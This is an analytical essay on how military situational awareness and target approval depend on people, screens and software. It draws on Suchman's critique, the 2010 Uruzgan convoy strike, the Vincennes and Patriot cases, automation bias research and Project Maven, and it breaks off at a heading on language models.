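Suchman's work on war asks how something comes to count as a situation a soldier could be aware of, rather than simply moving awareness from one mind to a larger one. In an interview (Gross and Suchman 2021), she says that she was never directly engaged with cognition as Hutchins was, and thought about people and machines "much more relationally".

In *Situational Awareness*, Suchman (2015) examines armed drones and robots, and connects the effort to keep "our" bodies safe with the effort to keep distant wars from coming too close to home. According to a passage reproduced in *Meatspace?*, a post on Derek Gregory's blog, operators' bodies become working parts of the weapon system as other people's bodies become targets. It becomes harder to say where agency lies in that system.

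Suchman (2016), in *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary*, gives the example of FlatWorld, a training simulator built by a US Army-funded institute in California. Its rooms had real doors and props and opened onto a projected city. In a recorded demonstration, the lead designer walks through the rooms as gunfire and calls to prayer play. A "bad guy" with a scarf around his head and an automatic weapon appears, and the designer uses a tablet to replace him with an American infantryman.

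Soldiers usually understand situational awareness as recognising a threat that is already there. Suchman argues that training also helps produce the enemy they then recognise. The FlatWorld simulator illustrates this well, since someone had to decide what an enemy looks like before a trainee could spot one. It is weaker evidence about combat, because the designer was demonstrating technology and the talk does not show that people trained in FlatWorld later misidentified anyone.

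Suchman's 2022 paper extends the argument to command systems. She writes that military planners assume the world exists apart from the apparatus that senses it, and treat ambiguity on the ground as noise around a clear signal. Karen Barad, by contrast, includes the observer in the apparatus. Suchman borrows the historian Paul Edwards's phrase "closed world" for the hope of containing war within a system of sensors and computers. This view tends to leave out the force's own effect on what it observes. For example, people may scatter because they hear a drone, and an analyst may then record their movement as suspicious.

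Kunduz also shows how reports can remove uncertainty. People who spent time there found that loyalties and local alliances shifted often, but written reports attributed attacks to "insurgents" or "Taliban" because those were the official terms. Suchman concludes that data analysis can only reinforce such problems, since it relies on the categories it receives. That claim is too strong, because an analyst could also use data to find inconsistent labels. But a program trained only on those reports has no access to the doubts their writers left out.

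How far this undermines Robert Work's aim depends on what he wants commanders to perceive. A better sensor might settle whether a truck contains rockets, since that doesn't depend on who is looking. But no sensor alone can settle whether the driver is taking a direct part in hostilities, because that is partly a legal judgement. A Pentagon planner could accept this and still reasonably want better sensors, but would be wrong to treat the legal judgement as another reading that can be scored against a recorded value, as it is in a simulator.

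### Why another rule doesn't supply judgement

In *Openings*, Suchman (2018) generalises the point about the law of war that she had made to United Nations delegates two years earlier. She says such frameworks "presuppose, rather than specify" the comprehension and judgement people need to apply them. She says she became alert to this through ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday situations together.

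For example, civilians lose protection from attack while taking a direct part in hostilities. To clarify how this applies to drivers, a lawyer might add that delivering ammunition to an active firing position counts as direct participation. An officer must still decide whether a particular place is an active firing position or a farm where fighters stopped last week. Defining "active" might narrow the disagreement, as good guidance does, but somebody would still have to recognise whether that definition, or any later one, fits the situation in the field.

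In the 2016 briefing, Suchman calls this openness in rules "strategic vagueness" and regards it as useful because it lets competent people fit a rule to the circumstances. It is also why a checklist on an approval screen can't guarantee a considered approval, since an officer can tick "target confirmed as military" without a good way to find out whether the target is military.

The argument shows that more rules won't replace the ability to apply them, but not that only people can have that ability. Suchman needs a further claim to reach that conclusion, and she makes it in 2018 when she writes that artificial intelligence lacks the necessary comprehension and judgement "now and for the foreseeable future". Later evidence about what machines can do could disprove that claim.

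### What has changed since 2016

In April 2016, Suchman told the UN meeting that AI and robotics, whatever else they had achieved, had made no progress in giving machines situational awareness in uncontrolled surroundings. She said sensors might detect a person but could not make the distinctions among people that the law demands. Recognising a face or a way of walking required an existing database or profile. In combat, she added, opponents also work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave.

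This judgement was defensible when image software could label many objects but could not discuss what was happening in a scene, but by 2026 it is out of date. Shoker and Dorsey report in *Testing the Limits* that the Pentagon has used machine vision in targeting since 2021, including to identify targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces also used large language models to identify and rank targets. General-purpose models can now describe a photograph, compare it with a written report and suggest what further information would help. In Endsley's terms, machines are useful for perception and for at least some of what she calls comprehension, whether or not any of this should be called awareness.

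Nobody has shown publicly that these systems can reliably tell fighters from civilians in combat. Shoker and Dorsey point out that the tests AI companies use to decide whether a model is safe to sell don't cover the law of war or military decision support. The Pentagon has reported that new tools, including an assistant called AskSage, cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. No one has independently verified the figure, and it doesn't measure whether the information was correct.

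Suchman's later argument relies less on claims about what machines can never do. *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that such systems need large, up-to-date sets of labelled data, and that the Pentagon and allied militaries don't publish the details needed to assess their validity. Generative AI adds information whose origin and reliability are hard to check. This is a better argument than the 2016 one, partly because armed forces could answer it by publishing good evidence.

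The argument that situational awareness depends on the arrangement around the operator doesn't rely on the claim that there has been no progress. Even in the 2016 briefing, Suchman makes it separately from her case that programmers cannot encode the law. On a ship like the one Hutchins studied, for example, a satellite receiver can now give the navigator the ship's position directly, often more accurately than three sailors with sights and a telephone. But the navigator's awareness still depends on the equipment, probably more than before. The navigator also loses the triangle formed by the three bearings, unless somebody keeps taking bearings to check the receiver.

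Suchman's claim that human judgement is irreplaceable depends on what machines can do, so a system that proved reliable in combat would weaken it. Such a system might still need an officer to catch its remaining errors.

Shoker and Dorsey accept that the technology has advanced but still conclude that evaluators should test the whole sociotechnical system, which includes the model, its data and interface, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work. Evaluators could do this by planting known errors among a model's recommendations in a realistic exercise, then varying how much time officers have, what evidence they can open and whether they can reach the analyst. If officers with the same model and similar training catch many more errors under some conditions than others, the difference comes from the arrangement. If the catch rate hardly changes, that would count against the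 critics.

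## How did a civilian convoy in Uruzgan come to be seen as a target?

On 21 February 2010, two US helicopters destroyed three vehicles on a road in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The vehicles carried about 30 civilians, according to *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (Los Angeles Times, 2010). Americans on the ground, in the air and at bases in Nevada and Florida had tracked the convoy for almost four hours, and most believed that it carried Taliban fighters.

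Counts of the dead differ. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, notes that village elders identified 23 dead, while US investigators counted 15 or 16. The Stars and Stripes article *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* gives about two dozen. According to Holder, the passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted. They were travelling together and in the dark because they thought it was safer.

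Critics of remote warfare return to this strike partly because it left such a full record. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011), in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*, published the official transcript of the radio traffic and cockpit conversation. Major General Timothy McHale's investigation for the Army fills about 2,000 pages and includes 57 interviews. Derek Gregory used this material to reconstruct the night in the blog posts *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) and *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. The transcript includes everything the drone crew said among themselves, but other people's words only when they were on the radio to that crew, so it leaves out, for example, what the officer who ordered the strike said to the man standing next to him.

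### Who could see what

A US Special Forces team landed with Afghan soldiers and police near the village of Khod at about 3 a.m. to look for a bomb factory. They could not start searching until 6:15. While they waited, they intercepted radio messages urging Taliban fighters to gather for an attack. The team's captain, as ground commander, could authorise a strike, and an air controller with him handled radio contact with the aircraft.

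| Who | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Gunship crew, overhead until 5:34 | Infra-red sensors and intercepted radio messages | Enough detail to tell men from women and children |
| Drone crew, Nevada | The best video, a radio link to the controller, typed messages from the analysts | A wide view, or any sound from the convoy |
| Image analysts, Florida | The same video at lower quality, and a digital map | A direct link to the controller |
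| Ground commander and controller, Khod | Intercepted messages, reports from their own patrols, spoken descriptions from the aircraft | The video and the analysts' messages |
| Helicopter crews | Radio briefings and a map of insurgent activity | The video |
| Command post, Kandahar | The video on large screens, a map, a military lawyer | A quick way to reach the ground commander |

The Predator drone's pilot worked with a sensor operator, who aimed the camera, and an intelligence coordinator, who read out the analysts' messages. Another airman at the base compared the camera's view to looking through a soda straw. For most of the journey, the camera showed the leading pickup, in which all the passengers were male, and part of the vehicle behind. The women and children were in the other two vehicles.

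The ground commander had decided not to bring a portable receiver that would have shown him the video, reasoning that analysts with a large colour screen would see more than he could. The drone crew did not know he could not see the video, so they did not know how much depended on their choice of words.

### From "bad" vehicles to "tactical movement"

The gunship's crew reported the vehicles at 4:54, when they were five or six kilometres from the nearest troops. The controller replied that they were "bad" and that the team would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". The only link between the vehicles and the intercepted messages was that the vehicles were in the same area and heading roughly towards Khod. Holder treats this reply as a summary of the whole operation. The controller had already decided who was in the vehicles, and the team still had to find the evidence that the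 rules required.

The US rules of engagement let troops strike first in response to "hostile intent", meaning a threat of imminent force, and specified that "imminent" did not necessarily mean "immediate". In practice, tactical manoeuvring (moving to gain an advantage over an opponent) counted as evidence of hostile intent. At 5:03 the controller cited it as grounds for a strike. The gunship's crew could see warm bodies but not who they were, so they asked for the drone to check.

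Within minutes of finding one of the vehicles, the drone pilot reported "definite tactical movement". Holder says the pilot had overheard the controller's earlier exchange with the gunship. The pilot was therefore repeating the controller's own interpretation back to him, and because the pilot had a camera, the controller could easily have mistaken this for independent confirmation. Gregory reports that the pilot later told McHale he had meant that the people weren't moving in the random way he would expect of "normal civilians".

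During the search for weapons, the sensor operator noticed cold patches on the men's chests, and the pilot said that they hid weapons under their clothes to prevent identification. By that reasoning, the men appeared to be Taliban whether or not the crew saw a rifle. McHale found that the observers had positively identified three weapons in more than three and a half hours. Holder says that even those identifications were wrong. Gregory adds that rifles are common in Afghanistan, so a few among that many men would hardly have indicated an attack.

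At 5:22 and again at 5:31, the ground commander held off because the vehicles were too far away and nobody had confirmed any weapons. The lack of confirmed weapons affected whether the Americans thought they were allowed to strike, but it did much less to change their minds about who was in the vehicles.

### How children became "adolescents"

At 5:36 the analysts in Florida typed that at least one child was near one of the vehicles, and a minute later that the child was helping men load it. The sensor operator objected that people wouldn't have children out at that hour and suggested the child might be a teenager. The pilot asked why the analysts hadn't written "possible child", and why they were quicker to report children than a rifle. At 5:38 the analysts reported two children, and the pilot then told the controller about "two possible children".

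The analysts' messages that an intelligence sergeant later read to the investigators did not include the word "possible". He maintained that every such call before the strike was only a possible one, but according to Gregory, none of those messages supports this.

When the convoy stopped at dawn, the analysts reported seeing an adolescent. The sensor operator said that teenagers can fight, and the coordinator added that anyone who picks up a weapon is a combatant.

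At 7:38 the pilot passed on a new count of 21 "military-aged males", no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed they were about twelve years old, and the pilot radioed that they were probably in their early teens. The analysts agreed on "adolescents", then reduced the number of adolescents to one. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. In the exchanges that Holder and Gregory reproduce, nobody had reported a child with a weapon.

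Holder points out that nothing in the scene changed during the two minutes this took. The participants agreed on a different word for the same figures, and the new word removed an obstacle to the strike. He argues that people who had already settled on a strike had a strong incentive to prefer descriptions that kept it permissible. He does not accuse them of knowing there were children and lying about it.

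"Military-aged male" is not a category in the rules of engagement, but Holder argues that in practice the term marked a man as a combatant until proven otherwise. The crew began using it at 5:34, when they thought they saw a rifle, and then used it routinely for the passengers. The controller told investigators that the term could cover a boy of 13, so even correcting "child" to "adolescent" could put someone in the category of likely fighters.

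The count of "no females" was also less informative than it sounded, because it depended on where the camera was pointing. One of the women later said that both men and women got out to pray at dawn, but the drone's infra-red video reduced people to indistinct shapes. The crew once remarked on men wearing jewellery "like a girl", without considering that they might be looking at women.

### Prayer, a bend in the road and an emergency call

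The convoy stopped for the dawn prayer at 6:17. A member of the drone crew (the pilot according to Holder, the sensor operator according to Gregory) took this as a sign of the Taliban, and the coordinator predicted that the people in the convoy were about to do something "nefarious". Most Afghans are Muslims, so the prayer did not distinguish fighters from anyone else.

The vehicles then headed west, away from Khod. At 6:40 the sensor operator thought they were just following the road and waited to see whether they would turn south again. Soon afterwards two jets flew over, and the ground commander came to believe that the noise had made the convoy change course. But according to the times in the transcript, the convoy was already heading west while the jets were still holding to the south.

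At 7:08 the controller suggested the vehicles were either trying to "flank" his team, meaning circle round to attack from the side, or going west to avoid contact. Both possibilities assumed they were hostile. In Florida, the lead analyst checked the map, saw that the convoy had passed every road it could have used to circle back, and typed that it was too far away to be flanking. The coordinator answered that the jets had spooked them. The pilot never passed on the analyst's assessment. He later told McHale that flanking was the "most conservative" interpretation because it kept American troops safe. One of McHale's officers said that to him a conservative call would mean not firing.

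The controller first asked to be told *if* the vehicles turned back towards Khod, but by 8:06 he was asking to be told "as soon as" they did. When an investigator later asked him whether the convoy could have done anything to avoid the attack, he said it could have gone north.

The request for helicopters also changed as it passed from one office to the next. At about 5:41 the ground commander had asked for what Special Forces informally called an "AirTIC", which brought aircraft nearby in case of a fight. A "TIC" (troops in contact) means that a fight has started. The request reached the helicopter base as a TIC, and the crews took off at 6:30 to help troops they believed were already in trouble. The lieutenant leading them radioed that 35 to 50 Taliban were moving on the team with heavy weapons mounted on trucks. Nobody watching the convoy had confirmed any heavy weapon. According to a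 passage reposted in *5000 Dollars and One Goat* (2015), on the blog Dead Wild Roses, the crews heard before they fired that there were three weapons and 21 military-aged males, but heard nothing about adolescents or children.

### A legal objection that never reached Khod

The night duty officer at the Kandahar command post had been in the job for three weeks. The senior officers were asleep, and the mission log has no entries for the two hours after 5:36. The officer who took over at about 7:35 could see from the map that the convoy was moving away, and he fetched the unit's lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan.

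Cowan asked how far the vehicles were from the team, and a sergeant measured 12.8 kilometres. He told the unit's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit, that he saw no hostile act or hostile intent in the video, and that there were not enough grounds for an airstrike. He thought that a few rifles proved nothing, and that any child analysts could make out in such poor video must be fairly young. Another unit offered Apache helicopters to stop the vehicles so that troops could search them. Petit's staff agreed, believing they had plenty of time.

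The staff did not know that the ground commander was about to order a strike, and he did not know about their plan. His team had probably switched off its satellite radio to save the batteries. To reach him, the staff would have had to type a message to the drone crew in Nevada, have the pilot radio it to the controller, and wait for the commander to turn on his satellite phone. The commander insisted that he had reported his intention to Kandahar between 8:20 and 8:30, but McHale's team couldn't check because the transcripts they had of his reports stopped at 6:50. The day officer said he would have stopped the strike if he had known.

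The helicopters attacked at about 8:46. According to Holder, someone reported women in the wreckage within six minutes and children within 25.

### A bad crew or a bad arrangement?

According to the Los Angeles Times, McHale concluded that the drone crew's reporting had been "inaccurate and unprofessional" and that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" any information that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also faulted the command posts, but he did not find that the strike had broken the law of war or the rules of engagement. General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander in Afghanistan, punished six officers and ordered a review of training. A release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, credited the ground commander with "tactical patience".

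There is good evidence against the crew. The pilot qualified a report that wasn't his to change and withheld another that contradicted him. The crew also talked eagerly about the coming strike. The strongest evidence is that the analysts, who had a poorer version of the same video, reported children and worked out that the convoy was leaving. One of them told McHale that the crew's desire to engage targets got in the way of their assessments.

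Critics of remote warfare look for the cause in the network and the categories its members used. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Suchman treats situational awareness as an "apparatus of recognition", in Karen Barad's sense of apparatus, which in this case separated friendly troops from a threat. She cites Gregory's view that the video made its distant viewers feel close to the soldiers they were supporting, while the Afghans remained alien to them. His reconstruction includes a detail that fits this view well. The crew spent long stretches debating whether one vehicle was a Chevrolet, a Ford or a jeep, and much less time on who was in it. Vehicles were easier to see than the people, but they were also more familiar to Americans.

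Lauren Wilcox, a feminist scholar of security whom Suchman quotes, argues that sharper vision is unlikely to prevent such mistakes when viewers already feel that the bodies they are watching are dangerous. The controller's response supports her argument, since the report of children did not make him doubt his view of the convoy. But the analysts and Cowan watched the same video, and they did not all reach the crew's conclusion. A wider, clearer picture might also have shown the women in the other vehicles, whom the controller could hardly have redescribed as young fighters so easily.

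Ethnomethodologists work from the participants' own talk. *Targeting Legality* (2018) urges researchers to study the social, technical and legal organisation of drone operations on its own terms. *Unprofessional vision*, by Elsey, Holder and colleagues, takes up Michael Lynch's observation that widely circulated videos of military and police misconduct turn evidence and expertise into practical questions. This approach is good at showing how an interpretation builds up turn by turn, as when "children" became "adolescents", but is less suited to explaining why one person resisted the interpretation and another didn't.

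The crew's faults leave a lot unexplained. The controller called the vehicles "bad" a quarter of an hour before the drone found them, and like the crew, he treated the children as possible fighters. The crew didn't turn a precaution into an emergency call, and they had no part in keeping Cowan's opinion from the ground commander.

McHale also saw failings that went beyond individuals. He criticised the inexperienced night staff, the improper use of AirTIC, and the habit of using "positive identification" to mean spotting a weapon, when the rules defined it as reasonable certainty that a target is legitimate. He recommended banning the term "military-aged male" because it presumed hostility. Senior Special Forces officers objected, but McChrystal agreed with McHale.

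Holder's strongest criticism of the investigation is that it never faulted those involved for their lack of interest in whether the passengers were combatants. This is hard to reconcile with McHale's finding that the crew ignored or downplayed signs that they were not. Holder's criticism is better supported in the case of the controller, whom McHale praised in the report as the most mature voice on the radio and did not seriously question about the children.

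### Would a better crew have prevented it?

McHale thought the analysts' assessments could have prevented the strike if the crew had passed them on. That is plausible for their assessments of the vehicles' movement. The ground commander had already waited because of distance, so a clear message that the convoy had passed the turnings to Khod might have made him wait again.

More accurate reporting about the children would probably have made less difference. The controller heard about two possible children at 5:38 and again at 7:38, and his answer about armed 12-year-olds would have applied equally if the reports had left out the word "possible". A better crew also could not have changed the commander's other information. From 7:44 he had new intercepted messages telling fighters to gather, and his patrols reported women and children leaving their villages, which he took as a sign that an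 attack was coming.

In the Kunduz strike a few months earlier, the pilots repeatedly questioned the order, but the attack still went ahead. Scheffer uses the transcript of the aircrews' radio traffic to analyse the 45 minutes after a weapons officer responded hesitantly. Kunduz shows that a crew's doubts may not stop a strike, although a different officer was in charge there, under different procedures.

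A direct link between the staff in Kandahar and Khod might have saved the passengers, even with the same crew. The ground commander would probably have learned at about 8:30 that a lawyer saw no grounds for a strike and that other helicopters could stop the convoy. A more careful crew might also have saved the passengers, so the case doesn't support the strong view that replacing people changes little unless the arrangement changes too. But the link would have protected against more kinds of error, because it didn't depend on one crew noticing its own mistake.

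### What can one disaster prove?

One case is enough to refute the claim that several hours of video, trained analysts, a lawyer and a human decision are together a reliable safeguard. It can also show in detail how a safeguard fails, but not how often.

The main difficulty is that the record exists because the strike went wrong. Crews may talk about "tactical movement" and "military-aged males" just as loosely when the people they are watching are fighters, but nobody publishes those transcripts. They may also do so when someone voices a doubt and the commander calls off the strike. If so, these habits are common and only occasionally lead to civilian deaths. Or this crew may have been unusually bad, and the Uruzgan file isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. Hindsight makes it harder still, since a remark that sounds damning now that we know children died might have passed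 as ordinary caution if the trucks had been carrying rockets.

Holder acknowledges that he has only one case but gives two reasons for thinking it matters more widely. The first is that researchers have found people working to satisfy rules in similar ways in courts, police patrols and halfway houses. This makes the pattern believable, though most of those settings have little in common with a drone crew at night. The second, better reason is that the investigators, who were in a position to know, treated much of what happened as normal practice. But in another paper, Holder warns against generalising about a large organisation from the work of particular people in it.

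Two other mistaken strikes provide a little more evidence. *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes an error in which the participants were again scattered, across Nevada, Indiana, California and a valley in Helmand. *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021), an official fact sheet on a US strike that killed civilians in Kabul, recommended measures against confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) and better sharing of situational awareness during missions. The same kinds of problem evidently recurred with different people more than a decade after Uruzgan, although investigators examined these cases because the wrong people died.

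Evidence from routine work would help more. Suchman cites an ethnographic account by Lindsay, who served with a US special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province. He describes how the unit's everyday procedures for producing targets reinforced its own view of the area and its preference for raids and strikes over other kinds of engagement. His account is also a single case, but nobody selected it because of a disaster. However, it covers how a unit builds its target list over months, not what a crew says in the minutes before an attack. For evidence of those conversations, Holder asks governments to release transcripts and video of operations in which nothing appeared to go wrong.

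## How do screens and software limit what an approver can question?

Captain Cowan, in Kandahar, could object to the Uruzgan strike partly because he had a map and a sergeant to measure distances on it. An approver who works from a screen similarly depends on what the software shows.

Suppose the officer deciding about the rocket truck has a list of vehicles ranked by software. The truck is third, with a picture, a label and a confidence score. The officer can easily ask whether the picture really shows a truck. To ask why another vehicle came fortieth, the officer has to scroll down to find it, and the officer won't know to ask about a vehicle the software discarded. The label's wording also affects what the officer thinks to ask. An officer who reads "rocket truck" might check the location, while one who reads "truck, seen once near a suspected weapons store" might ask about the store.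 If the entry appears two minutes before the truck reaches a tunnel, some questions will take too long to answer.

The officer can still refuse to approve, or telephone the analyst. But the officer can raise a doubt with a click only if the screen has an option for it. Raising any other doubt means making a call, delaying the decision and perhaps facing some embarrassment.

### The airliner that seemed to descend

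On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with about 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and ships by radar and displays them on consoles and large shared screens. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. Two missiles hit the airliner about seven minutes after takeoff. Captain William Rogers had known of a possible threat for less than four minutes when he decided to fire.

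Aegis recorded its own data, so investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the recordings with the crew's reports. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found large differences between the two.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending during the last 15 miles or so; several remembered about 7,800 feet |
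| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Only the code that the airport had assigned | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about three miles from its centre | Off the line that airliners usually followed, apparently moving to attack |

The correct altitude was in the system the whole time, but the large screens could not show it in real time. They showed each aircraft as a symbol with its course and speed, and operators could add a label of up to 24 characters. To see the altitude, someone had to select the aircraft on a console and find the figure among about ten other items on a text display. Rogers was following the gunboats and relied on an air-warfare officer beside him. That officer's console showed the altitude, but he accepted what a petty officer was calling out over the internal circuit.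 He later told investigators that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

The F-14 report began with a setting on the equipment that queries aircraft for identification. An operator selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the equipment did not follow it automatically. It kept receiving signals from near the airfield, probably including one from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague attached that label to the airliner on the large shared screen. About a minute later an officer noticed that the aircraft was climbing, jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the room was noisy and the screen already labelled the aircraft an F-14.

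Even before the F-14 report, the crew had entered the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the findings that Rogers would have had to treat an aircraft in that category much the same way. Crowe meant this as a defence of the captain, but it also shows how much was already settled once the aircraft was in that category, since somebody now had to prove it harmless within minutes. One sailor checked the airline schedule but overlooked the flight. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a Navy history, attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

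Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a sailor convinced he was watching an attack unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought the sailor might have confused range, which was falling, with altitude. Cox instead attributes the reports to a mix-up over track numbers. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then changed this to 4131, the number that the nearby frigate *Sides* was using. When Rogers asked about 4474, that number belonged to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier, and the answer he got correctly described the jet instead of the airliner.

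Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of track numbers because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but someone could still have asked about the airliner under its old number. His timeline shows an operator briefly selecting 4474 when that aircraft was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew remembered for the airliner. But the petty officer testified that he reported a falling altitude several times, which one misdirected question can't explain. If Cox is right, at least one false report arose because the software had changed the number people needed to use when asking about the airliner.

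The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. So this isn't a case of people trusting a machine too much. But the main display was designed without altitude, and Fogarty asked the Navy to reconsider that. It is less clear how much difference altitude would have made. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it settled the matter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe's first public account repeated the crew's version, with the plane diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

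The captain of the *Sides* judged from his own radar that the aircraft was an airliner. Cox writes that the captain kept this to himself because he assumed the more advanced ship had better information.

### Patriot crews who trusted the system

Fifteen years later, US air-defence crews made nearly the opposite mistake. Patriot is a ground-based system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as a missile homing on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 that it had classified as a ballistic missile, killing three aircrew. These aircraft were two of the 11 targets that US Patriot units fired on in that campaign.

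The screen gave operators little reason to object. It displayed the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. A missile icon showed what the software had decided but not, by itself, how close the decision had been. The crew could not easily find out from anyone else either. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with weak links to other radars and sometimes even to its own headquarters. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft also performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) called for controllers to be able to talk directly to aircraft.

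The board thought the whole design was poorly suited to this war. It was largely automatic, because a heavy missile attack would leave no time for deliberation, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. But crews faced only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Even a very small chance of misclassifying a friendly aircraft becomes serious over that many flights.

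A general at Fort Bliss, the Army's air-defence centre, saw a lack of vigilance and "absolute trust in automation" among operators, and asked Army researchers how this had come about. They read the inquiry documents, interviewed people and watched crews train. Hawley (2007) traces the problem back two decades in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Engineers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without working out whether people could do it. Operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information never properly reached the crews. Training consisted largely of drills, and the Army often gave key positions to inexperienced people. Hawley thinks the operators did show automation bias, but that they had also done what the Army taught them.

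This is an assessment after the event, and the general had asked for a broad explanation, so it's no surprise that Hawley found broad causes. But the earlier test results are hard to dismiss. If a crew doesn't know that its system confuses aircraft with missiles, it has no particular reason to doubt a missile icon. Both Hawley and the board recommended giving operators more control, and Hawley insisted that this required crews with more expertise as well as different software.

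Telling approvers to be more sceptical of computers would have helped the Patriot crews, who trusted the machine's classification too much, but might have made things worse on the *Vincennes*, where people would have done better to trust the machine's data more. In both cases, the approver needed a quick way to check the current interpretation against other evidence.

### What experiments on automation bias can show

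Experiments can measure how often people accept bad advice from a machine, at least for simple tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance on AI also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and how the adviser was described.

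The first result favours an individual explanation. People doing the same task relied on the machine to different degrees, partly because of how much they knew, so an army could probably improve its approvals somewhat through education. Short courses might be risky, though, if a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine. The other results fit a structural explanation better. An organisation decides how hard its approvers' task is and how it describes the software to them, and the Army had described Patriot to its crews as trustworthy.

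The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. They judged one aircraft at a time, with no commander waiting and no long list of targets, and they were not deciding whether to kill anyone. A professional might check more carefully, or might check less on the two-hundredth target of a shift. The study also wasn't designed to compare a screen that shows contrary evidence with one that hides it, which is the comparison STS critics most need. It shows that personal and situational factors both have an influence, but not which matters more in a targeting cell.

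### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. US forces had far more footage than analysts could watch, and software that marked vehicles, buildings and people could direct analysts to the parts worth seeing. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after employees protested. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines many more kinds of data and supports planning as well as analysis.

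In the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson traces much of Project Maven's original vision to Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran it. Cukor was an intelligence officer frustrated by poor record-keeping in Iraq and Afghanistan and by the separation between intelligence staff and the people who carry out operations. Manson says much of his effort went into bypassing that separation and delivering AI directly to operations. This could get a warning to troops before a bomb went off. But when one department hands information to another, someone may ask where a claim came from, and a shared platform can remove that opportunity along with the delay.

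According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into a common picture of the battlefield. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* also lists military databases and open sources, which might include social media.

These accounts suggest roughly this sequence for the rocket truck. An image model marks the vehicle in drone video. Maven compares the detection with other reports and with database records on the area. If the truck meets the staff's criteria, it becomes a target nomination, a proposal that someone with authority can accept or reject. The system then identifies the unit best placed to attack and generates options, including the weapon and the direction of approach. After the strike, it helps assess the damage, and that assessment can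 lead to new nominations.

In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems but can now select a target and a way of attacking it by clicking on one screen, and then move to "actioning that target, all from one system". The formal procedure still involves many more people. Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes six stages, from a commander's request for options to the orders that operations staff issue to the units. Maven compresses at least some of these stages. A click may follow an hour of argument among the staff or a single glance, so the small number of steps on screen doesn't show how carefully anyone checked.

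*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls the result a "single pane of glass". A shared view might have helped in Uruzgan. But when eight or nine systems are separate, the user can see them disagree. If Maven has already reconciled them, the commander may see one truck at one location and no sign that two sources placed it elsewhere, unless the designers chose to keep the conflict visible. On the *Palau*, the navigators could spot a bad bearing from the size of the triangle. It isn't clear from public accounts of Maven whether its users have anything similar, such as the age of each record or a warning that a target rests on a single source.

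### What language models add, and how much is on record

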